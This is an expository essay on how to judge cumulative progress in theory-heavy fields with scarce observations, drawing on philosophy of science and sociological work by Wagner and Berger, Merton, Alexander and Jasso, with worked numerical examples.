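# How to judge cumulative progress in theoretical research when observations are scarce

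## What it means for theory to accumulate, and how scarce observations obscure it

Theoretical research is cumulative when later work keeps, corrects or extends earlier results, so that researchers know more than before and not merely something different. Mechanics is the usual example. Newton's formula for the kinetic energy of a body of mass m and speed v is ½mv². Einstein's special relativity gives a more complicated formula, but at speeds well below the speed of light c it equals ½mv² + ⅜mv⁴/c² + …, and for a car or an aircraft the terms after the first are too small to matter. A modern textbook can therefore present Newton's theory as a special case and estimate its error.

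Between antiquity and the end of the seventeenth century, no single view of the nature of light won general acceptance, as the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn observed in a passage quoted by the newspaper Greater Kashmir. Schools with roots in Epicurus, Aristotle and Plato coexisted. Each writer on optics felt obliged to rebuild the subject from its foundations and chose rather freely which observations to build it on. Newton later drew on concepts and techniques from these schools. Kuhn did not think their members were bad scientists, but he thought their work added up to something less than a science.

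The two patterns are hardest to tell apart in fields that produce a lot of theory but have few stable observations to test it with. Parts of sociology, international relations, fundamental physics and consciousness science fit that description. So does research on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend.

### Change, output and agreement

Progress, unlike mere change, implies improvement. As the philosopher Dellsén (2021) points out in *Understanding scientific progress*, researchers therefore have some reason to take up a project if finishing it would bring progress. Change alone doesn't give them that reason, even if a field replaces its whole vocabulary every fifteen years.

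Output is easier to count than progress, but Ilkka Niiniluoto objects in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Progress* (2002) that publication counts and citation indices leave out what the publications contain. To judge whether a paper advanced knowledge, someone has to work out which problem it solved and compare that with what the field knew at the time. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher proposed that the number of important publications is the square root of the total. If this alleged regularity holds, a literature of 10,000 papers contains 100 important ones, but counting the papers would not identify them.

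Agreement can mislead too. Heavy citation shows that a work influenced a community, but it may have moved that community in the wrong direction. Two centuries ago, doctors would have told a patient with an infectious disease that the cause was miasma, impure air from decomposing matter. More agreement about miasma would not have brought medicine closer to discovering that germs cause disease.

Counts and consensus may still serve as indicators of progress. Niiniluoto distinguishes real progress, which can happen without anyone knowing it, from estimates of progress based on the available evidence. These estimates get corrected fairly soon when observations are plentiful, but can stay wrong for a long time when observations are scarce.

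### Four accounts of progress, and a year without new data

Dellsén, in *Scientific Progress: Four Accounts* (2018), compares the main philosophical accounts of what progress consists in. He starts with theories of the atom. Dalton took atoms to be indivisible, Thomson put electrons inside them, Rutherford added a nucleus, and Bohr restricted the electrons to fixed energies. Each of these theories is strictly speaking false, yet hardly anyone would want to return to an earlier one, so progress cannot simply be the discovery of truths. A year without new data is a harder test, and the accounts differ on whether theory can progress during it.

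Karl Popper's idea was that science progresses when its theories come closer to the truth. His own definition of closeness failed because it could not rank two false theories against each other. Niiniluoto, in *Optimistic Realism about Scientific Progress*, defends a repaired version, on which a theory T gets a score Tr(T,C) between 0 and 1 for how well it matches a complete description C of the world. Nobody knows which description is the true one, so researchers can only estimate the score by weighting each possibility by its probability given the evidence E:

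ExTr(T,E) = Σ Pr(Cᵢ|E) · Tr(T,Cᵢ)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the evidence makes possibility A 70% likely and possibility B 30% likely. On a scale of closeness to the truth, the old theory scores 0.5 if A is true and 0.6 if B is true, while a new theory scores 0.8 and 0.3. Switching to the new theory raises expected closeness to the truth from 0.53 to 0.65, so it looks like progress, but if B is true, the switch was a step backwards. In a year without new data, the estimate can rise only because someone thinks of a better theory for the old evidence or calculates what that evidence implied. There is also a standing objection from David Miller that the ranking of two theories can flip when they are translated into another language, which is a problem for any field whose schools do not share a language.

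Kuhn, and later Larry Laudan, defined progress without reference to truth. On their view, a field progresses when its theories solve more of the problems its members recognise. Some problems are empirical, such as why hydrogen emits light only at fixed wavelengths, which Bohr's theory explained and Rutherford's could not. Others are conceptual, such as a contradiction within a theory or between a theory and its neighbours, and researchers can resolve these without data. By this standard, a field could make excellent progress in a year without observations. That progress may come too easily, however, because researchers can also meet the standard by reclassifying an unsolved problem as a pseudo-problem.

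Bird (2007), in *What is Scientific Progress?*, argued that progress is the accumulation of scientific knowledge. Knowledge requires truth, belief and justification, so a correct but unjustified conjecture does not count. Justification can come from calculation as well as from experiment, so a new proof would count even in the year without data. When a theory is false, like Bohr's, Bird counts the weaker true claims that follow from it. Rowbottom (2010), in *What scientific progress is not*, replied that unjustified beliefs may be progressive too.

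Dellsén's own account, in *Scientific Progress: Knowledge versus Understanding* (2016), defines progress by understanding rather than knowledge. Science progresses when scientists grasp how to correctly explain or predict more of the world than before, whether or not they have justification for the theory they use. His main case is Einstein's 1905 paper on Brownian motion, the jitter of small particles in a liquid. Einstein derived such a movement from the kinetic theory of heat, which says that heat is the motion of molecules. Physicists still disputed that theory, and Einstein could not tell whether the movement he had derived was the one people had seen under the microscope. The paper therefore gave nobody knowledge of a new theory or phenomenon, but it would be absurd to deny that it was progress. On this account, theorists can make progress without new data by showing how an existing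 theory would explain a puzzling phenomenon, provided that the explanation is correct.

That proviso excludes a case Bird had used, that of Nicole Oresme, who believed in the fourteenth century that hot goat's blood could split diamonds. A theory that explained this would have solved a problem in Oresme's view, and Bird took that as a reason to reject the problem-solving account. Dellsén agrees about Oresme, but Einstein, unlike Oresme, correctly explained something real. In 1905, however, nobody could be sure of that. A field short of observations may contain papers of both kinds, and its members can say of each theory only that it would explain the phenomenon if it were true. Dellsén considers whether Bird could count such conditional claims as knowledge, and so as progress, and replies that Oresme could have made one too.

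On Dellsén's view, some useful theoretical work promotes progress without itself being progress. In *Promoting Scientific Progress*, Dellsén defines promoting progress as, roughly, raising the amount of progress one should expect. A new concept that later lets someone state a better theory only promotes progress in this sense, and often it is clear only afterwards whether a concept has done so.

### Paradigms and the five values

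Kuhn said that optics lacked a paradigm before Newton. In the narrow sense, a paradigm is a piece of work that a community treats as a model, such as Ptolemy's computations of planetary positions or Lavoisier's use of the balance in chemistry. Researchers find new puzzles and ways to approach them through this model, and they judge solutions against it. Kuhn also used the word for all the theories, methods, instruments and values that a community shares. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, he thought that a field without a paradigm, called pre-paradigmatic, has little opportunity for collective progress. Even a single school struggles, because its members spend so much effort arguing over fundamentals with other schools. The field leaves this state when someone produces a solution impressive enough to draw members away from the rival schools.

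Scientists who share a paradigm accumulate solved puzzles. A scientific revolution preserves most of these solutions, but not necessarily all. The phlogiston theory, which held that burning releases a substance, could explain why metals are more alike than their ores. The oxygen theory that replaced it better explained the weights of substances in chemical reactions, but had no comparable explanation for the similarity of metals. Philosophers call the loss of such an explanation a Kuhn-loss. Because of it, even the history of chemistry is not cumulative in the strictest sense.

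The label "pre-paradigmatic" can mislead because it suggests that a field without a paradigm is on its way to one, which may not be the case. Kuhn was writing about the natural sciences, and a Routledge guide to his book notes that he did not see the same pattern of development in sociology or anthropology.

*Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (Kuhn, 1972) lists five standards by which scientists choose between theories. Kuhn's definitions make it fairly easy to sort the standards by their need for new data, though he did not do so himself.

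| Value | What it asks of a theory | What researchers can judge without new observations |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Its consequences agree with existing experiments and observations | Fit to the data in hand, which rival theories may share |
| Consistency | It contradicts neither itself nor accepted theories of related matters | All of it |
| Scope | Its consequences extend far beyond the facts its makers set out to explain | How far the consequences extend, but not whether the untested ones hold |
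| Simplicity | It brings order to phenomena that would otherwise stand apart | All of it, once they agree on a measure |
| Fruitfulness | It discloses new phenomena, or unnoticed relations among known ones | The unnoticed relations only |

When no new data arrive, theories have to be judged mostly by their consistency and simplicity, and astronomy shows how unreliable those criteria can be. Copernicus's system, with the sun at the centre, was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler revised it drastically, more than sixty years after Copernicus's death. An astronomer in 1580 had respectable reasons to stay with Ptolemy. His system fit the physics of the day, which explained how stones fall and how water pumps work, and which required a stationary earth. Which system was simpler depended on what one measured. Computing a planet's position took about the same labour in both, but to account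 for the rough qualitative features of planetary motion, Copernicus needed one circle per planet and Ptolemy two.

Combining the values does not help much either. Suppose three theories rank A, B, C on accuracy; B, C, A on simplicity; and C, A, B on scope. A beats B on two of the three values, as B does C and C does A, so a majority vote among the values has no winner. *Objectivity, ambiguity and theory choice* discusses an argument by the philosopher Samir Okasha, who used a theorem of the economist Kenneth Arrow to show that this problem is general. No rule that meets certain desirable conditions turns such separate rankings into a single overall one.

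### When several theories fit the same data

The values matter as much as they do because of underdetermination, where the available evidence does not settle which of several theories to accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of someone who spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. The total rules out six oranges, but if the person bought at least one of each fruit, four combinations remain possible: eight apples and one orange, six and two, four and three, or two and four. One more observation, such as that there are seven pieces of fruit in total, leaves only four apples and three oranges.

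Keeping earlier results does not remove the problem. Niiniluoto notes that classical mechanics is a limiting case of infinitely many theories that contradict one another. Relativity therefore needed more in its favour than recovering Newton's formulas.

Underdetermination is often temporary. Tulodziecki cites the rivalry between the particle and wave theories of light as a case that new evidence eventually settled. In one important experiment, Foucault found that light travels faster in air than in water, as the wave theory predicted and contrary to the particle theory. The physicist Pierre Duhem objected that the result counted only against the particle theory together with all the other assumptions used in the prediction, and did not show which of them was wrong. This difficulty also arises in practice. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's theory and supposed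 that there was another planet, which led them to Neptune in 1846. They tried to explain irregularities in Mercury's orbit the same way, but the planet they proposed, Vulcan, does not exist.

A much stronger thesis is that even all possible evidence would not single out one theory. Norton (2003), in *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?*, regards this as "little more than speculation" resting on a poor account of induction. Even if Norton is right, temporary underdetermination is enough to keep rival schools going for a working lifetime in fields where observations are scarce.

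### Three different ways to be short of evidence

In the simplest case of scarcity, observations are few or poor. Einstein wrote in 1905 that his information about Brownian motion was "so lacking in precision, that I can form no judgment in the matter". More and better measurements can fix this problem, and waiting for them does not weaken the theory.

More measurements help less when the object itself changes. The economist A. W. Phillips reported in 1958, using nearly a century of records, that British wages had tended to rise faster when unemployment was low. Policymakers came to treat the pattern as a trade-off in which they could accept a little more inflation for a little less unemployment. In the 1970s inflation and unemployment rose together. Economists usually explain this partly by saying that workers and firms had come to expect inflation and allowed for it in their bargaining.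 The old observations could all be correct and still be a poor guide to the new economy, and a theory that failed on the later figures might have been right about the earlier ones. Such changes make it hard to keep a running total of results.

Results can also be impossible to compare because researchers use different terms and methods, even when observations are plentiful and stable. Light was never hard to observe, but the schools of optics before Newton had no standard methods and no common set of phenomena that every theory had to explain, so one school's success was not automatically a problem for the others. Newton's *Opticks* changed this in the eighteenth century. It taught that light consists of material corpuscles, and physicists looked for the pressure that the corpuscles ought to exert on solid bodies, which the early wave theorists had not done. Physicists later gave up this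 theory, but it had made their results comparable because they were all looking for the same effect.

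## Four kinds of theoretical work

People use the word "theory" for several different activities, and whether theory in a field is growing depends partly on which one they mean. When the sociologists David Wagner and Joseph Berger published *Do Sociological Theories Grow?* in the *American Journal of Sociology* in 1985, many of their colleagues doubted that sociological theories did grow. Wagner and Berger thought much of this pessimism came from mixing up different kinds of work.

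Wagner and Berger distinguished three kinds of theoretical work. A framework, which they called an "orienting strategy", is a broad set of concepts and directives about what to study and how. A unit theory is a set of linked claims that addresses one specific problem. A research programme is a series of related unit theories and the research that bears on them. They also mentioned commentary on the classics, which is often treated as theory in sociology although it studies earlier texts rather than society.

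### Frameworks

Wagner and Berger's examples of frameworks include Marx's claim that history is the history of class struggles, and the American sociologist Talcott Parsons's claim that every social system has to meet four needs. He called these adaptation (obtaining resources from the environment), goal attainment (setting aims and getting people to pursue them), integration (keeping the parts of the system working together) and pattern maintenance (passing on the values and motives the system relies on). Frameworks like these give researchers questions to ask and a vocabulary for the answers. If Parliament changes the law of inheritance, a Marxist historian will ask which class gained, and a follower of Parsons will ask which of the four needs the change served.

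Wagner and Berger argued that frameworks seldom grow, and they gave three reasons. One is that followers apply a framework's principles to new material and restate them, but rarely change them. Parsons is a partial exception, since he settled on the four needs only in the 1950s, after years of work with other categories.

Another reason is that one framework rarely replaces another permanently, in the way that later chemistry replaced phlogiston. Giddens and Turner (1999), in *Teoria social hoje*, the Brazilian edition of their 1987 survey of social theory, describe several that came back after a period of neglect. Symbolic interactionism, which studies how people work out meanings when they interact, had revived in the United States, and structuralism had revived in Europe. Fewer sociologists followed Parsons than before, but his approach had also found new advocates.

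The third reason is that a framework's claims are directives, which no test can settle. If a historian finds no class conflict behind a war, a Marxist can reply that the historian should have looked at the grain trade, or at an earlier decade. Abend (2008), in *The Meaning of 'Theory'*, makes a similar point about the statement that society is a system. He reads it as short for "society can profitably be thought of as a system", because he cannot see how anyone would determine whether the original statement is true.

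A framework can be faulty without getting a fact about society wrong. Its principles may contradict each other, its concepts may be so loose that two researchers using them classify the same strike differently, or it may lead to no useful research.

Giddens and Turner do claim one advance at this level. Sociologists had long been divided between explaining action by causal laws and understanding what it means to the people involved (*Verstehen*). Empiricist philosophers had treated *Verstehen* as a kind of empathy that could at best suggest hypotheses. Giddens and Turner write that work in several philosophical traditions had shown this division to be a mistake, since questions of interpretation arise in natural science too. If they are right, sociologists learned something about their frameworks by argument alone. But agreement remained limited. In the same book, George Homans argues that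 sociology should look for explanatory laws and arrange them in deductive systems, while Giddens argues that people can remake their society and so undo any such laws.

### Unit theories

Merton (1949), in *On Sociological Theories of the Middle Range*, complained that the word "theory" was in danger of becoming meaningless. He reserved it for logically connected propositions from which one can derive regularities in the data, and a unit theory fits this definition well. Elsewhere in the same book, *Social Theory and Social Structure*, he illustrated the definition with an argument reconstructed from Émile Durkheim's study of suicide (1897):

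1. Social cohesion supports the members of a group when they are under stress.
2. Suicide rates depend on how much stress people suffer without relief.
3. Catholics have more social cohesion than Protestants.
4. Catholics should therefore have lower suicide rates than Protestants.

This argument could be wrong in several ways, and researchers know roughly what to look for in each case. The conclusion might not follow from the premises, Catholics might not be more cohesive, or Catholics might have the higher suicide rate. The data may also be misleading, since critics have long suspected that Catholic communities recorded some suicides as other kinds of death, which would partly explain their lower rate.

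In *Constructing Social Theories* (1968), Arthur Stinchcombe argued that evidence supports such a theory more strongly when researchers have confirmed more of its consequences, when those consequences are more varied, and when other plausible theories do not also predict them.

Durkheim's theory of suicide illustrates the conditions. Finding that Protestants have higher suicide rates than Catholics in one more German province would add to the number of confirmed consequences, but little to their variety. Durkheim also reported that married people killed themselves less often than unmarried people of the same age, and that suicides fell during political crises, when people draw together. These findings add variety because a peculiarity of German Protestants is unlikely to explain a fall in suicides during a crisis in Paris.

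Distinctiveness requires a rival theory. One rival might be that mental illness causes suicide and social bonds play no part. Groups with more mental illness should then have more suicides. In Durkheim's figures, women slightly outnumbered men in asylums, but men committed the great majority of suicides. This counts against the rival, at least if asylum numbers are a fair guide to mental illness.

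Wagner and Berger accepted that this kind of support matters, but thought Stinchcombe's conditions miss how theories relate to one another. A theory can collect confirmed consequences for decades without changing. Suppose another sociologist then proposes that only family ties protect people, and specifies how many ties it takes. At first this theory will have fewer confirmed consequences than Durkheim's, only because nobody has had time to test it. Scoring the two theories separately will not show that the new one is a more exact version of the old one. Stinchcombe's third condition does bring in other theories, but only as rivals to eliminate.

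So a unit theory can gain support, but for growth in Wagner and Berger's sense one has to look at what comes after it.

### Research programmes, and what frameworks contribute to them

In a research programme, later unit theories refine earlier ones, apply their ideas to new problems, compete with them, differ from them in one mechanism or unite two of them. Berger had a stake in the argument because he had worked on such a programme since the 1950s. It began with the question of why some members of a discussion group gain more influence than others although they started as equals. Berger proposed that members form expectations about how much each can contribute, and give more chances to speak to those from whom they expect more. He and his colleagues later applied the same idea to groups whose members differ from the start, for instance in sex or military rank.

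A research programme can go wrong even when none of its claims is clearly false. Its latest theory may only patch the previous theory's failures, or researchers may quietly drop a result that the previous theory could explain. The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed judging a series of theories by whether the later ones predict anything new. A programme can grow even when individual theories in it fail, if their successors explain what they got right and correct the rest.

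Programmes also provide the best case for frameworks. In *Van theoretische oriëntaties naar verklarende theorieën* ("From theoretical orientations to explanatory theories"), Wippler argues that nobody can falsify the statements in a framework because they are only partially specified. "Economic conditions shape political beliefs", for example, leaves open which conditions, which beliefs and in what direction. According to Wippler, sociologists either look for the assumptions behind such statements or fill in the gaps until they have a hypothesis that could fail. One could claim, for instance, that workers in large factories vote for socialist parties more often than workers in small workshops at the same wage. Wippler recommends filling in the gaps, because it gives critics more to criticise, and cites sociologists who had done so for symbolic interactionism, functionalism and Marx's historical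 materialism, among others.

On this view a framework earns its keep by the programmes it generates. In Dellsén's terms, it promotes progress without itself being progress.

This standard is reasonable but lenient. If the claim about factories and workshops turns out to be false, the Marxist framework survives, because there are many other ways to fill the gaps. A framework could generate fifty theories that are all wrong, so the number of theories counts for little unless some of them survive testing. It can also be hard to tell which framework a theory should be credited to. Durkheim's claim about cohesion and suicide would fit in Parsons's scheme, under integration, though Durkheim published it before Parsons was born. The standard is little help in judging a new framework, since its programmes don't exist yet.

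### Commentary, and Merton's case against mixing it with theory

Commentary interprets texts. Commentators ask, for example, what Max Weber meant by a passage, where he got an idea, how his views changed, and what they imply for a later question. They can make mistakes and correct them. English readers long knew Weber's image of the modern economic order as an "iron cage", Parsons's 1930 translation of *stahlhartes Gehäuse*. Later scholars and translators pointed out that the German is closer to a casing or shell as hard as steel. Readers now know more about Weber than they did in 1930, so commentary can accumulate knowledge, but the knowledge gained from this correction is about Weber and not about capitalism.

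Merton wanted to separate the history of theory, which includes false starts, outdated doctrines and fruitless errors, from what he called its systematics. The systematics contain only the parts of earlier theory that have so far survived empirical tests. He thought sociologists mixed the two and produced chronological summaries of doctrines with some biography, which were neither good history nor usable theory.

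Merton's model was natural science, where any student knows more physics than Galileo did and nobody needs to read Galileo to learn it. He thought the strictest test of cumulative knowledge was whether ordinary minds can now solve problems that great minds once could not begin to solve. Literature is different because each generation reads the old plays and novels for itself. Merton placed sociology between the two but thought sociologists should take science as their guide.

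He did allow two uses for old texts. Sociologists could search them for information and untested ideas that later researchers had overlooked, or study them as historians, asking about the authors' social backgrounds, how their ideas spread, and what happened to those ideas along the way.

### Alexander's defence of the classics

The best-known reply is Alexander's *The Centrality of the Classics* (1987), which defines a classic as an earlier work that has a privileged status compared with contemporary work in the same field. People in the field believe they can learn as much from it as from their colleagues, and defer to it without first asking for proof that it deserves deference.

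Alexander thinks natural scientists can do without classics because they agree on so much that is not empirical, rather than because their fields are empirical and cumulative, as Merton assumed. They agree, for example, on which problems matter and what a good solution looks like, which they learn from the model solutions that Kuhn called exemplars. Sociologists lack this agreement, and Alexander thinks this is partly because of what they study. They study mental states, or the conditions in which people have them, and two observers can disagree about what someone was doing even when both watched. Their descriptions also tend to carry judgements, as when one author writes "riot" and another writes "uprising". If sociologists cannot agree on what happened, they will agree even less on abstractions from it. They therefore have to argue about presuppositions all the time. Alexander calls this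 argument discourse and regards it as a normal part of social science.

Classics then serve as common reference points in the argument. An author who calls a study of hospitals Weberian saves several pages of explaining what kinds of causes the study will consider. Connell (1997), in *Why Is Classical Theory Classical*, writes that researchers quite commonly describe their papers as Marxist, Durkheimian or Weberian.

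This seems to explain why sociologists keep citing the same few authors. But some of the advantages Alexander lists look more like drawbacks. Sociologists can use a classic to argue for a general position without stating the criteria for judging it. They need not even acknowledge that they are having a general argument, and they have strategic reasons to cite a classic whether or not it helped them. Unstated criteria are hard to correct, so it is probably harder to accumulate results in a field where people argue this way.

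Alexander also has an intellectual argument, which I think is stronger. He argues that some authors see more than others. He says that Erving Goffman, who studied face-to-face encounters, became a model for others because of his sensitivity to the nuances of behaviour rather than his methods or the theory he inherited. He also asks whether any Marxist since Marx has written political and economic history as subtle as *The Eighteenth Brumaire of Louis Bonaparte*, Marx's account of the French coup of 1851.

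If ordinary researchers still can't do what Marx did in 1852, sociologists have a good reason to keep reading him. But on Merton's test, that inability would count against sociology's progress. So Alexander's argument justifies reading the classics, but it doesn't show that papers about them add to cumulative knowledge about society.

Commentary may still lead to new theory. In *Metatheorizing in sociology*, Ritzer (1990) distinguishes three products of the systematic study of theory: a deeper understanding of existing theory, a new theory, and an overarching perspective. When someone develops a new unit theory from rereading Durkheim, other researchers can test it like any other, and it no longer matters much whether that person read Durkheim correctly.

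Classics can serve as reference points only while sociologists roughly agree on which works count as classics. In *The destruction of the classics of sociology*, Sell (2025) describes how this agreement is breaking down, as critics object that the usual trio of Marx, Durkheim and Weber leaves out women and authors from outside Europe. Parsons's 1937 list included Vilfredo Pareto and Alfred Marshall alongside Durkheim and Weber, but not Marx, so the trio was never as fixed as it looks. Sell accepts much of Alexander's argument and worries that sociologists will lose their shared basis for negotiating theoretical differences, which may make the field more uniform.

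### Merton's and Abend's lists compared

Merton also listed what his colleagues called theory: methodology, general orientations, analysis of concepts, interpretations after the fact, empirical generalisations, derivations from established propositions and codification of such propositions, and theory in his strict sense.

Interpretations made after the fact are the easiest to mistake for unit theories. Merton's example was a finding that unemployed people read fewer newspapers than before. A sociologist might explain this by saying that anxiety makes it hard for them to concentrate. If they had read more, the sociologist could have pointed to their spare time. Both explanations are plausible, but neither has passed a test, because each was made to fit a result that was already known. Either could become a unit theory if someone derived a further consequence from it and checked that consequence.

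Abend instead asked what sociologists mean by the word "theory", and he found seven meanings, which he numbered. The table below matches Merton's and Abend's lists to the four kinds of work, which neither of them did.

| Kind of work | In Merton's list | Among Abend's meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | General orientations; much analysis of concepts | 5: an overall perspective from which to see and interpret the world |
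| Unit theory | Theory in the strict sense | 1: a general proposition relating variables; 2: an explanation of one particular phenomenon |
| Research programme | No entry of its own; codification comes closest | None |
| Commentary | Not listed; belongs to the history of theory | 4: the study of authors such as Marx, Weber and Habermas |
| None of the four | Methodology; empirical generalisations; untested interpretations after the fact | 3: an original reading of what some phenomenon is about; 6: an account with a normative core; 7: work on special problems, such as how individual action relates to social structure |

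The gap in the row for research programmes is understandable, because a programme is a set of relations between theories over time, and people seldom call that "a theory". But someone who looks for growth in whatever sociologists call theory can easily miss research programmes, which is where Wagner and Berger expected to find it.

Abend would object to using any such table to decide who is doing real theory. He calls it the "Socratic error" to assume that the word "theory" refers to one thing whose true nature sociologists could discover. The error leads to a common dispute at journals, in which a referee rejects a study of a single revolution for making no theoretical contribution and the author insists that it makes one. The referee is thinking of general propositions, which one case cannot establish, while the author means an explanation of that revolution, which one case can support.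 They may disagree only about what the word means. Abend noted that in 2008 sociologists were still debating questions that Merton had raised in the 1940s, from much the same starting points and without nearing consensus.

His warning is a good one, but it doesn't refute Wagner and Berger's main point. However sociologists use the word, a claim relating two variables can fail a test, unlike a directive.

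### Sorting a given paper

A quick way to sort a paper is to ask what would show that its main claim is wrong. The question has to be about the main claim because many papers open with commentary and close with advice about what to study.

- If a letter, a draft or a closer reading of a text would do it, the paper is commentary.
- If an observation or a gap in the reasoning about the world would do it, the paper proposes or tests a unit theory. If it also states how that theory relates to earlier ones on the same or a neighbouring problem, it is part of a research programme.
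- If nothing would do it, and the paper mainly recommends concepts or questions, it offers a framework.

Abend illustrates the first of his seven meanings with a theory stated in Bert Useem's 1980 paper on the movement against school busing in Boston. White residents there protested against a court order that sent children to schools outside their neighbourhoods to desegregate the schools. According to the theory, people with few ties to others in their community and little sense of belonging to it are the most likely to join a social movement. A rival theory holds that people with strong ties are easier to mobilise. Useem compared the two using interviews with residents, and found that those more attached to their neighbourhood were more likely to take part.

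Useem's paper deals in unit theories, because a new survey would count against it if the residents with the weakest ties turned out to be the ones who protested. It also belongs to a research programme on why people join protests, because it compares two existing theories on that problem. It is not commentary. Sociologists often trace the idea that protest comes from weak ties to Durkheim, but proof that he never believed it would not affect the Boston result. If Useem had argued only that sociologists should pay more attention to community ties, the paper would have been a contribution to a framework, and no survey in Boston could have counted against it.

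## How one theory can improve on another

Wagner and Berger expected to find theoretical growth in the relations between unit theories. In their 1985 article, they distinguished five such relations by asking whether two theories address the same problem, whether they have the same structure (the concepts and the claims that link them), and whether their predictions conflict.

| Relation | Problem | Structure | Predictions | What counts as a gain |
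|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elaboration | The same | Similar, with refinements | Largely the same, but more of them or more exact ones | Scope, precision, rigour or fit to data |
| Proliferation | Different | Shared ideas, plus whatever the new problem requires | About different things, so they rarely conflict | Old ideas explain a new class of phenomena |
| Competition | The same | Different | In conflict, often over a wide area | One theory succeeds where the other fails |
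| Variation | The same | Nearly identical, except for one mechanism | In conflict over a small area | Researchers learn which mechanism operates, or when |
| Integration | Those of both earlier theories | Combines parts of both | Most of the earlier ones, and usually a new one | One theory does the work of two and adds something |

Elaboration, proliferation and competition can occur in any programme, but variation and integration are usually possible only once a programme is well developed, because theorists can't swap one mechanism for another until they have written the mechanisms down.

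### Expectation states theory

Berger's own programme, expectation states theory, illustrates most of these relations. Its first theory, from the late 1950s, explains how some members of a group of equals gain more influence than others and why their advantage tends to last. According to the theory, members act on their expectations about who is good at the task, and the resulting behaviour seems to confirm those expectations.

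The later theory, the theory of status characteristics, covers groups whose members are unequal from the start. Suppose a jury contains men and women, and the jurors believe that men are generally more competent. They will expect more of the men, even though the case has nothing to do with sex, unless something shows them that the difference is irrelevant. This is proliferation because the theory applies the same idea, that expectations produce influence, to a new problem. Either theory could be wrong without the other being wrong.

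The first version of the status theory dealt with simple cases, such as two people who differ in one characteristic. An elaboration published in 1977 covered any number of characteristics and showed how to calculate their joint effect. Each characteristic gets a weight between 0 and 1, depending on how directly it bears on the task. Take invented weights of 0.4 for military rank and 0.2 for education. Someone who is ahead of a partner on both gets an expectation score of

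1 − (1 − 0.4)(1 − 0.2) = 0.52

and the partner gets −0.52. The score is less than the sum of 0.6 because each further advantage adds less when the person already has others. Someone ahead in rank but behind in education gets 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. The larger the gap between two people's scores, the more influence the higher-scoring one should have. With one characteristic, the formula gives back the earlier theory's prediction, so the new version keeps the old result while gaining scope and precision.

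Researchers tested such predictions in a standard experiment in which two people in separate booths judge which of two nearly identical patterns contains more white. Each then hears that the partner disagreed, which is often untrue, and gives a final answer. The more often people stick to their first answer, the less influence the partner has.

The same programme produced a case of variation. Some researchers proposed that people disregard part of any conflicting information instead of combining it all. Both theories predict that someone ahead in rank and education will have more influence. Their predictions differ for someone ahead only in rank, whose score is 0.2 if people combine the information but 0.4 if they ignore education. Experimenters therefore know which pairs of people to test. The experiments mostly supported the theory that people combine the information.

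Competition between theories is harder to settle. In 1981 Lee and Ofshe proposed that people defer to a confident manner and that status itself has little effect. They reported an experiment in which manner mattered much more than status. Defenders of expectation states theory replied that a confident manner is a cue to ability, so it should change expectations. Both sides could therefore agree that manner affects influence but disagree about which theory the result supported.

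According to Heidt's *The Growth of Criminological Theories* (2003), Wagner at first considered competition the least productive relation between theories, because conflicts between theories with different structures are very hard to resolve. Wagner later made an exception for competition between whole programmes, because a programme, unlike a single unit theory, can adjust its theories in response to a rival.

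### Three shapes of programme

Wagner and Berger classified programmes by the basic relation that dominates among their theories. A linear programme grows mainly by elaboration, and its latest theory should be able to do whatever the earlier ones did. A branching programme grows mainly by proliferation. Expectation states theory is a branching programme, and it has no single latest theory because its branches deal with different problems. In a competing programme, two or more lines of theory offer explanations of the same thing, and theorists elaborate each line in response to the others.

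It helps to know whether a programme is linear or branching before judging it. A critic who expects every programme to be linear will complain that the theorists in a branching one keep changing the subject. The complaint is fair if they abandoned the old problem because they couldn't solve it, but not if work on it continues in another branch.

### Joining two theories

Agarwal's *Integrating models and integrated models* quotes a passage in which Wagner and Berger say that successful integration of two theories is rare, but is often "the clearest evidence of progress". The requirements for successful integration depend on how the two earlier theories were related.

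When two earlier theories are variants, a new theory can improve on them by stating when each applies. In bargaining research, for example, deterrence theory and conflict spiral theory both cover a union and an employer that can do each other serious damage. Deterrence theory predicts that greater power to hurt on both sides makes each more afraid of retaliation, so both use threats and punishments less. Conflict spiral theory predicts that both use them more, because each side expects an attack and is tempted to strike first. The theories differ over whether fear of retaliation or expectation of attack prevails. Samuel Bacharach and Edward Lawler joined them by specifying conditions under which each process should operate.

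This kind of integration is a gain only if researchers can check the conditions beforehand. The claim "deterrence works unless a spiral starts" predicts nothing because it fits every outcome. A condition based on how equal the two sides' power is, for instance, would be much better, since an observer could measure it before the bargaining begins.

When two theories apply the same ideas to different problems, combining them requires finding a link between the phenomena. Berger and colleagues did this for status and pay in 1985. People expect higher-status colleagues to be better at a task and to earn more. If these two expectations are connected, a prediction follows that neither a theory of status nor a theory of pay makes alone. Telling a group that one member earns more should raise its opinion of that member's ability, even if the pay was set at random.

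Competing theories are the hardest to join because they describe the world in different concepts. Joining them requires a common language that can express the claims of both. Guillermina Jasso's work on distributive justice, the question of when people regard a reward as fair, shows how this can be done.

### Distributive justice worked through

Equity theory holds that people compare ratios of reward to investment. A situation is fair to two workers A and B when

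reward of A / investment of A = reward of B / investment of B

Suppose Anna earns £20 for four hours of assembling bicycles, and Ben earns £40 for eight hours of the same work. Both earn £5 an hour, so there is no injustice according to equity theory.

According to status value theory, a branch of the expectation states programme, a comparison between two people can miss an injustice they share. The theory instead compares a person's actual reward with what people of that kind usually receive. If bicycle assemblers generally earn £10 an hour, Anna expects £40 and Ben £80, and both are underpaid.

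A third worker, Clara, works four hours like Anna but earns £60. Equity theory implies that there is an injustice between them because their ratios of pay to hours are 5 for Anna and 15 for Clara. It does not show whether Anna gets too little, Clara gets too much, or both. Status value theory implies both, but does not quantify how unjust each reward is.

In 1978 Jasso proposed such a number:

justice evaluation = ln(actual reward / just reward)

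Here ln is the natural logarithm. A just reward gives ln(1) = 0, underpayment gives a negative number and overpayment a positive one. Anna's evaluation is ln(20/40) = −0.69 and Clara's is ln(60/40) = +0.41. Both women's earnings are £20 away from the just reward, but Anna's evaluation is about 1.7 times as far from zero as Clara's. Clara would have to earn £80 for her evaluation to be as far above zero as Anna's is below it.

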